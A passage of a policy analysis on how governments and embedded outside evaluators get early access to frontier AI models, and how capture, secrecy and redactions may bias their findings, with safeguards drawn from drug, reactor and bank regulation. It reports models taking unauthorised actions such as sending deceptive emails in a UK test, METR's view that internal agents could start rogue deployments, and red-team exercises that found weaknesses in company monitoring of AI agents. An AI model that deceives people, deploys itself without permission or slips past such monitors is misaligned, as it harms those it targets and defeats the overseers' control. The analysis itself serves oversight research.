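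Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The framework is therefore very different from the NRC's years of meetings. Reviewers who see an almost finished model for a month have little time to grow attached to it or, on the other hand, to get it changed.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for the framework's text and legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, citing national security and confidential business information among other grounds (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). It did so despite its September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

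The government had to list the records it was withholding. They include the framework, which is seven pages long, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was therefore clearing companies' partners before it had finished the rules, which supports Conner's argument.

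### Who takes part, and whether it helps them

The table combines NIST's announcement with press accounts of the August briefing: Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), Fortune's *Baffling* (2026) and Semafor's coverage.

| Developer | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | At the August briefing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
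| Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, since May 2026 | Not named in these accounts |
| Meta, Nvidia | No | Yes |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | No | Some smaller firms, but officials generally left these groups out |

The framework excludes open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, although officials told companies they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

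In September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them and enable regulatory capture. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point. The argument is strongest for a company that has just caught up with the leaders. Such a company would face the same review without having read the rules, and it might not volunteer for a process it knows nothing about.

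The companies that take part in testing may also influence the tests. SecureWorld argues that they help to define what "safe AI" means for national security. That is plausible, but there is no public record of a company getting a test changed. Participants could also benefit if customers prefer models that appear to have government approval.

However, giving the government early access to models has not made their release predictable. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with CAISI for almost two years when the government restricted their models in June. Their agreements with CAISI did not prevent the restrictions, though they need not have contributed to them. The government probably targeted the two companies because their models were among the most capable.

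A review also takes time. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million a month and has $60 million left, while a large rival has enough cash for five years. If neither earns anything during a 30-day review, the start-up spends about 17% of its money and the rival spends less than 2%. The start-up avoids this cost if its models fall below the framework's threshold, as many companies' models probably do.

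Exclusion could benefit open-weight developers. Nolan reports the view that it helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a former Biden adviser told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese companies a "boost", according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework may therefore favour large closed developers over small closed ones and put both at a disadvantage to open rivals. Only sales and release dates over a longer period could show which effect is larger.

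### Could the companies capture their testers?

People worried about capture in AI policy before most of these agreements existed. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials address, 13 mentioned advocacy and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts mainly feared weak, missing or lopsided regulation. These are the opinions of a small group and cannot show that industry changed any particular decision. But the concern about information applies to early testing, because the developer supplies the model and knows far more about it than the tester.

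A developer can decline to give CAISI a model or ignore its advice, and CAISI cannot block a release. According to SecureWorld, CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, and Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that it has no mandate to make companies report AI incidents. An agency in this position needs the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to word its findings gently. Laffont and Tirole's model is another reason for concern, because in it a company gains most from a tester's silence when nobody else can see the results.

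The export controls changed this balance. The Commerce Department both runs CAISI and enforces the controls, so a developer may now be afraid to refuse CAISI's requests. It may also be less willing to hand over a model without safeguards if another part of the department could use the results against the developer, so stronger enforcement could reduce what CAISI learns from testing.

Reviewer commitment is probably less of a danger at CAISI than at the NRC, because CAISI's testers do not sign approvals that they would later have to disown. A tester could still overrate a fix they had suggested. There seems to be no published staff survey, inspector's report or failure rate showing whether this happens.

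In the best-known move of staff between AI companies and the government, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up shares in Anthropic to become CAISI's director in 2026. He held the post for only four days because White House officials objected to his ties to the company, according to SecureWorld. They may have wanted to prevent a conflict of interest or to continue the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic. But the government also needs people who understand these models. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained that it had not hired the experts it needed to decide on releases, according to PYMNTS.

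### A British tester loses access

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal powers, so it depends heavily on the companies whose models it tests. In July 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access on and important safeguards off. It reported 19 unauthorised actions by the models against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, according to Nolan.

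Ruberry (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September. The order of events is the only evidence that the company was punishing the institute for unwelcome findings. The US framework could also have been the reason. Conner lists as an open question whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

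Whatever the reason, the institute could not insist on access. If testers come to expect such refusals, they may soften their reports to keep their access, even if no company asks them to.

### Government pressure through early access

Early access can also give a government power over the companies whose models it tests. The James Madison Institute argues that once officials can block a company's revenue, they can demand concessions. Later demands might not serve the public, even if the first ones do. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back one company's model while a favoured rival releases its own.

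There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework in these ways. The worry comes partly from a dispute outside the framework. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the label "Orwellian", according to SecureWorld. Three months later the government took the company's best models off the market. That decision may have had nothing to do with the label, and even Conner accepts that it may have been legitimate.

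Favouritism of this kind could happen without a captured regulator or a reviewer attached to a product, and it could hurt a large company as easily as a small one. To distinguish it from honest caution, an investigator would have to compare how officials treated models of similar ability from different companies. The 28 withheld messages would be a good place to start, because they record which partners the government cleared and when.

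## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. These embedded evaluators can study a model while the company is still training it, which government testers with a month's access to a nearly finished model cannot do. But embedded evaluators have no legal power, and the company decides whom to admit and what to show them. The best evidence on how such evaluators behave comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, but has also admitted that its need for good relations with AI companies affected how it worked.

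### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also supported embedding evaluators in the leading companies and named METR as a suitable evaluator, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access too, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

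Both companies also promised evaluators some freedom to publish. Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", as quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

The closest existing model is the bank supervisor who works on a bank's premises, and the New York Fed's experience suggests that such supervisors can become too deferential. The law requires banks to admit these supervisors and lets them demand records and order a bank to change its practices. But an embedded evaluator has only a contract, which the company can decline to renew, just as Anthropic declined in September to give its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute.

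Embedded evaluators can't block a release. A bank supervisor can make a bank act on a finding even when barred from publishing it, but an embedded evaluator can only persuade the company or tell the public. The company's redaction right, its contractual power to remove material from the evaluator's published report, therefore matters a great deal.

### The first contracts

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after the essay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's Faculty business will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to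 Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research looks for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it runs.

In each of the six arrangements in the table, the AI company chose the evaluator. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, so free tokens let the evaluator use the company's models for free. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. A dash marks a detail that the table does not cover.

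| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Duration | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | From October 2026 | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions, which METR can disclose |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion | Comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years | No agreed standards for reporting as of September 2026 |
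| Apollo Research at OpenAI | — | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can describe the limits on its work |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Checkpoints and monitoring records from one large training run | Two assessments planned | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | On-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Reports to OpenAI and the public |
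| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | The internal workings of models | From November 2026 | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. NPR found the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. OpenAI gives each evaluator some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary action, but thinks the company appears to be retreating from its pledge.

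On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access might leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them. Apollo could at least say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

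Transluce's narrower task is to check how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce could find a weak test this way, but it won't be judging whether a particular model is safe.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than a regulator's, because OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. If Goodfire later had to judge those models, it would partly be judging its own advice. Mowshowitz cites press reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such an offer is a far bigger potential reward than the future jobs that theories of capture describe, though turning it down is some evidence of independence.

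Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business. But it makes money by helping other organisations use AI, so it has a commercial reason to want leading models to look safe and to stay on good terms with the companies that build them.

Most small developers also couldn't afford an arrangement like Accenture's. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, well above the entire $120 million annual budget of a start-up that spends $10 million a month. METR's model is much less expensive for the host, which mainly provides tokens and staff time, but few evaluators have METR's experience, and the largest companies have been the first to get them.

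### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR's first large assessment inside Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

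At 40 hours a week, this comes to about 1,100 hours, roughly what NRC staff spend on nine white papers. The work began a month before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic announced employee-like access only two weeks before the work ended. The assessment therefore mostly shows how METR behaved under the earlier, more limited terms. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

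METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, which METR estimated had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

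In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Scores from unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so what its members saw with inside access seems to have changed their minds.

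Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

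Redactions can mislead even if the company has a legitimate reason for each one. Suppose an evaluator finds ten important pieces of evidence, six alarming and four reassuring. If the company redacts five of the alarming ones because they contain trade secrets, readers see one reason to worry and four reasons not to. The worst misunderstandings can be prevented if the evaluator can publish an overall conclusion and say that it rests on hidden evidence, but readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

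Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned against relying on such trust. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and reach their own conclusions. This would make it easier to recognise a competent evaluator, and harder for a company to benefit from hiring an overly friendly one. Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to this standard in its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The November report was much further from it.

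Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still serious. Cotra also wants companies to learn from one another's safety work through published evidence, but the same details might help a rival train its models faster. That would conflict with the call Anthropic had just made for everyone to slow down. How much to publish therefore depends on how well an evaluator can separate information about risk from information about how to build a better model.

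### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be more than two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

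The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but readers could not have known how close to two the estimate was or how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The disagreement also concerned how Anthropic had applied its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra later went further in a personal post, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

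METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report. In its May review of the same subject, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions.

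These reviews are some evidence against reviewer commitment. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and METR was still finding faults in the last one. It was less critical in November than in May, perhaps because Anthropic's reasoning had improved or because METR had grown more sympathetic. To tell which, a reviewer who had never worked with Anthropic would need to read both reports.

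The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is weaker evidence of the evaluators' independence than their criticism that the company's public report understated this progress. The finding supported Amodei's earlier warning that AI was helping to build its successors. It might also have pleased some investors, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company had more reason to dislike the criticism.

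METR also has an older reason to be lenient. It developed an early version of the approach behind the safety policies that many AI developers now use, under which a company plans stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Having promoted the approach, METR might be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work. Saying that Anthropic may have crossed one of its own thresholds shows that METR is willing to test how a company applies the approach, but it doesn't question the approach as a whole.

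### What METR says about its own independence

METR itself has provided the clearest evidence that its closeness to AI companies affects its work. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

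METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". This affected how the process was designed. For example, a company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell anyone. Readers know that four companies finished, but they would not know if a fifth had withdrawn because it disliked the findings.

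The same concern influenced smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It said it still stood by its claims and conclusions.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good editing. But if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company, its reports would favour the companies even if every sentence in them were true. The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model can likewise withhold evidence but cannot invent it. METR's frankness is reassuring, because an evaluator trying to hide its dependence is unlikely to have published this account. However, METR can only disclose the influences it has noticed.

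The pilot also gave METR more freedom than its earlier agreements did, some of which had required a company's approval before publication. The four companies could redact their own non-public information but could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies' control over access is a stronger reason to doubt METR's independence than money is. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does use a significant number of free tokens, which a company could take away, but it could buy tokens with its own funds. Donations can't buy it access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and Reuters notes experts' concern that Anthropic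 and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

### The dispute over publication and staff

In October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, despite the promises of editorial freedom, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators might take what they had learned to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

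These accounts are anonymous and describe unfinished talks, so they don't establish what the companies finally required. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, are more favourable to the evaluator than the reported demands. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

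The rule against serving two companies can't apply to whole organisations, since METR now has agreements with both. It could still apply to individual employees, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But even this would strain a group as small as METR, whose website lists about 25 technical staff. Separate teams of six at four companies would use nearly all of them.

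The rule would protect trade secrets, but it could make evaluators less independent. An evaluator who works at only one company knows less about what is normal elsewhere and has more to lose if that company ends the contract. They would also spend longer with the same people, which in factory audits was associated with fewer reported violations. An evaluator who moved between companies would avoid some of these problems, but the companies have reason to worry about what confidential information that person might take with them.

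### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees to speak frankly to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

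The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

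The two accounts could overlap, because an employee may have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share something that the company's rules forbid. To decide who was right, an outsider would need to see the messages and the rules that applied when the researchers sent them. Even if other employees don't believe Korbak, they may say less to evaluators if they can't tell which conversations are safe.

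OpenAI's contract with Apollo bars the evaluator from publishing anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from the publication of rumours and mistakes, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of the kind of doubt that Boeing's authorised representatives raised internally and that never reached the FAA. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses, which gives the company a reason not to refuse but doesn't reveal what the employee said.

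### What late, outside testing misses

The case for accepting these risks is that an evaluator who arrives just before release may be too late. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage their risks, because they can be dangerous before public deployment. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments in early 2026, although they could not yet make them highly robust.

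Some safeguards also exist only inside the company, so an evaluator with access to just the public models cannot test them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. METR published summaries of the two exercises in March and October 2026.

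Early access can also save work. NuScale had to change its reactor near the end of a long review because the boron problem came up late. An AI company that discovers a fault partway through training may be able to fix it before building safeguards and products around the finished model. According to Anthropic, embedded evaluators can also see how the company makes decisions and verify that it keeps its safety commitments, which they could not do by examining the model alone.

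Evaluators who advise a company can become committed to their own advice. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. If OpenAI has fixed weaknesses that METR found last time, METR may be judging fixes that followed its own advice. Its staff might be proud of the fixes and trust them too readily, or they might know better than anyone where to look for remaining weaknesses. Assigning part of the new assessment to people who weren't involved in the first would help show which is the case.

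The risk also depends on what companies ask evaluators to do. OpenAI says its embedded assessments complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the system later proved dangerous, an evaluator who had endorsed its safety case would have an endorsement to retract, much like an NRC engineer who has signed a topical report. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and would rather have outside investigators produce and publish new evidence. Those investigators would have less to defend later, but only if the companies let them publish the evidence.

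## Safeguards for AI reviewers who meet developers early

Regulators of drugs, reactors and banks already use most of the safeguards that AI reviewers would need. No single safeguard deals with both biased decisions and unequal access, and researchers have tested few of them.

| Safeguard | Main risk it addresses | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams for advice and decision | Reviewer commitment | European Medicines Agency, in part |
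| Rotation | Personal ties, narrow attention | NRC resident inspectors |
| A second body with its own access | Commitment and ordinary mistakes | NRC's safeguards committee |
| Published records of meetings | Hidden influence of any kind | European Medicines Agency |
| Advice that does not bind | Commitment | NRC white papers |
| Limits on job moves | Capture through future jobs | US bank supervision |
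| Cheap early advice for small firms | Incumbent advantage | European fee discounts |
| Pooled funding | Leniency to win repeat business | Gujarat's audit trial |

### Separate teams for advice and decision

In 2017 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates the conduct of EU bodies, opened an inquiry into the European Medicines Agency (EMA). She wanted to know whether the agency's early advice to drug companies could influence its later assessment of their drugs.

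A working party of 24 experts prepares the advice. Two of them, called coordinators, lead the work on each company's questions. When the company applies for approval, a separate committee appoints two rapporteurs, who each assess the data with a team and draft a report for the committee to discuss. A coordinator could become a rapporteur for the same drug. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, one rapporteur had been a coordinator in about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, and both had been in one case each year. Only about two-thirds of the drugs had received early advice, so the overlap affected roughly 15% of the cases where it was possible.

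EMA argued that qualified experts are scarce in some fields and that excluding them could harm public health. Most national regulators and drug companies agreed, adding that using the same experts kept the agency consistent. Many academics and civil society groups replied that experts might feel bound by their own advice and fear for their reputations if they changed their minds. O'Reilly accepted that the committee sometimes disagreed with its rapporteurs. But rapporteurs' drafts can strongly influence the debate, and she thought people were naturally reluctant to go back on specific advice.

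In July 2019 the European Ombudsman asked EMA to separate the roles of advising developers and assessing their medicines as far as possible. She said that at least one rapporteur should have had no prominent part in the early work, and that EMA should publish its reasons for any exception. That November the agency agreed to separate the roles "to the greatest extent possible", according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019). The EU's recent reform of its drug laws also separates advice from assessment more clearly, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *European Commission and Parliament reach landmark political agreement*.

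The inquiry identified a risk of bias but did not look for biased decisions. A researcher could check whether drugs assessed by a former coordinator later received more safety warnings than similar drugs assessed by newcomers, though the sample would be small, at a tenth of two years' evaluations.

Separation slows the review because the new reviewers have to learn the product. They may also reject a plan that the company followed in good faith. Separation achieves little if both teams answer to a manager who attended the early meetings. In the eteplirsen case, the head of the drug centre joined the early briefings and leaned towards approval, so a rule that covered only the reviewers would not have applied to her.

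### Rotation

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Its inspection manual (NRC, 2013) limited each inspector's tour at a plant to seven years but did not limit the number of plants or the total years in the job, so inspectors could spend a whole career in the role by moving between plants.

The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how departing inspectors should hand over their duties and make sure that their successors know the site. Rotation also depends on having replacements available, and the agency tracks how well it recruits and keeps resident inspectors, according to its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024).

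A seven-year posting would be too long at an AI company, because leading developers release a new model about every two months and an evaluator would see about 42 releases in that time. But very short postings waste expertise. If a newcomer needs six months to learn a company's systems, an 18-month posting leaves 12 months of fully informed work, or 67% of the total, while a three-year posting leaves 30 months, or 83%.

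In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous assessment inside AI companies and accept that it could threaten evaluators' independence. Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, they suggest that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the findings. This would help if an evaluator had grown fond of the company's staff, but less so if the evaluator's whole organisation feared losing access, because the reviewers would share that fear.

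Resident inspectors watch plants that are already running, but a reviewer of a new model works towards a single large decision. To reduce the reviewer's commitment, the handover would have to come before that decision. Its date would also have to be fixed in advance, so that reviewers can't keep the project by playing down their concerns.

### A second body with its own access

The NRC's safeguards committee pursued the boron problem in NuScale's reactor by studying the design, but a second body that reviews an AI model also needs to run the model. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they spent six days on site instead of the planned two but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues.

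*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the study counts evaluators as independent only if they can keep working without a provider's approval, but a 2025 joint test shows how the problem arises. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. A second reviewer in Kenya's position would have to trust the first reviewer's results.

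A full second review would double the work and let more people see the company's secrets, while a narrower check would add less work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a reserve fund for repeat tests and second opinions, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

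A second body adds little if its members think like those of the first. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that many evaluators share friends, professional networks and views about AI risk with the staff of the companies they assess. Specialists in computer security or industrial accidents might notice different problems, though they would need time to learn about AI.

### Written and published records

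The FDA's missing records of its contacts with Biogen over Aduhelm show why the regulator should keep its own log. O'Reilly asked EMA to publish a detailed log for each drug, naming the experts who gave advice. EMA agreed to keep a log of its scientific advice and publish it once the drug is approved.

The agency had told her that it could not name its staff at early meetings because it had to protect them from outside pressure. Companies objected that publishing advice before approval would reveal commercial secrets and discourage them from asking for it. Publishing the advice after approval meets much of that objection. But if the log covers only drugs that reach the market, researchers cannot compare them with drugs that EMA refused or companies abandoned.

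For AI, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to file a plan before testing begins, naming the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. Evaluators would have to record and justify any later change, so they could not quietly drop a test that the company disliked. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, and the public a statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limits.

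Keeping more records can also make people less frank. Charnock and colleagues warn that documents such as board minutes may become subject to legal demands once a company shares them, and that employees may move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. The log should therefore cover calls and informal chats between the reviewers and the company, and record at least the date, the people involved and the subject.

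### Advice that does not bind the decision

EMA's scientific advice binds neither the company nor the agency. The agency told the Ombudsman that 15% of companies that followed its advice still failed to win approval, compared with 25% overall. Some of these companies' drugs probably didn't work, so the figures do not show how often reviewers changed their minds about the advice.

Non-binding advice lets a reviewer change course, though doing so may still be embarrassing. It is also less useful to companies. Henry and Ottaviani's model suggests that a company may give up on useful research if it cannot rely on the standard staying the same.

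AI reviewers could commit to a standard without committing to a result. They might agree early on that a monitoring system must catch 95% of a specified set of attacks, but not that a particular system will do so. If they learn of a new danger, they should be able to revise the 95%, as long as they give written reasons. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a stated version of a system and stated uses. This would keep a favourable review of one model from carrying over to a more powerful successor, the way the FAA's early view of MCAS carried over after Boeing had redesigned it.

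### Limits on job moves

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Mehta proposes a cooling-off period for government officials who want to join AI companies.

A long cooling-off period before evaluators can join AI companies would most affect the people those companies most want to hire, so it could drive the best candidates away from evaluation. Paying evaluators during that period would help, but it would add to the cost. Barring anyone with past ties to a developer from evaluation would be worse, because few people have the relevant experience. Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators disclose such ties and manage the conflicts of interest.

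Financial ties are easier to forbid. Apollo Research already bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. Kalkar and colleagues would extend this rule to people whose immediate family members directly hold shares in the company, and would stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they judge. But rules for individuals do not prevent a developer from offering to buy the whole evaluation firm, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire.

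### Cheap early advice for small developers

A regulator could give each small developer a fixed number of free hours. If 20 developers each used 100 hours, the total would be 2,000 hours, about what one full-time employee works in a year. Publishing the answers without the companies' names would help other developers with the same questions.

Mehta also suggests scaling safety duties to a system's capability, providing free compliance software, and letting start-ups try products under supervision. These measures could help more than free meetings if the main obstacle is the cost of following the advice.

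The people who give developers free advice should not also judge the finished models. The regulator would also need to count affiliates when deciding which developers are small. Otherwise, a large developer could set up a subsidiary to get free hours of advice.

### Are there enough experts?

The main objection to separation and rotation is that they replace people who understand a model with people who don't. This objection is serious because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff.

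Separating advisers from judges need not require more people, though. Suppose four developers each need three advisers and three judges, and each expert can take two of these 24 assignments. Twelve experts are enough if each advises one developer and judges another. But if developers insist that nobody work for two companies, each developer needs six experts of its own, and the total rises to 24. Exclusivity rules meant to protect trade secrets could therefore contribute more to a shortage of experts than the separation does.

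Where experts are very scarce, O'Reilly's minimum of one newcomer out of two is a good compromise. If, for example, an adviser catches 70% of the serious flaws in a safety case and a less expert newcomer catches 60%, replacing the adviser with the newcomer would make the review worse. But the two together would catch 88% if the flaws they miss are unrelated. Two advisers who had worked on the same draft might miss mostly the same flaws and together catch little more than 70%.

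These figures are invented. The newcomer could also lose the advantage by deferring to the expert, so both should write down their conclusions before they discuss the case. The factory audits suggest that, over time, better training could help as much as any rule about who sits on which panel.

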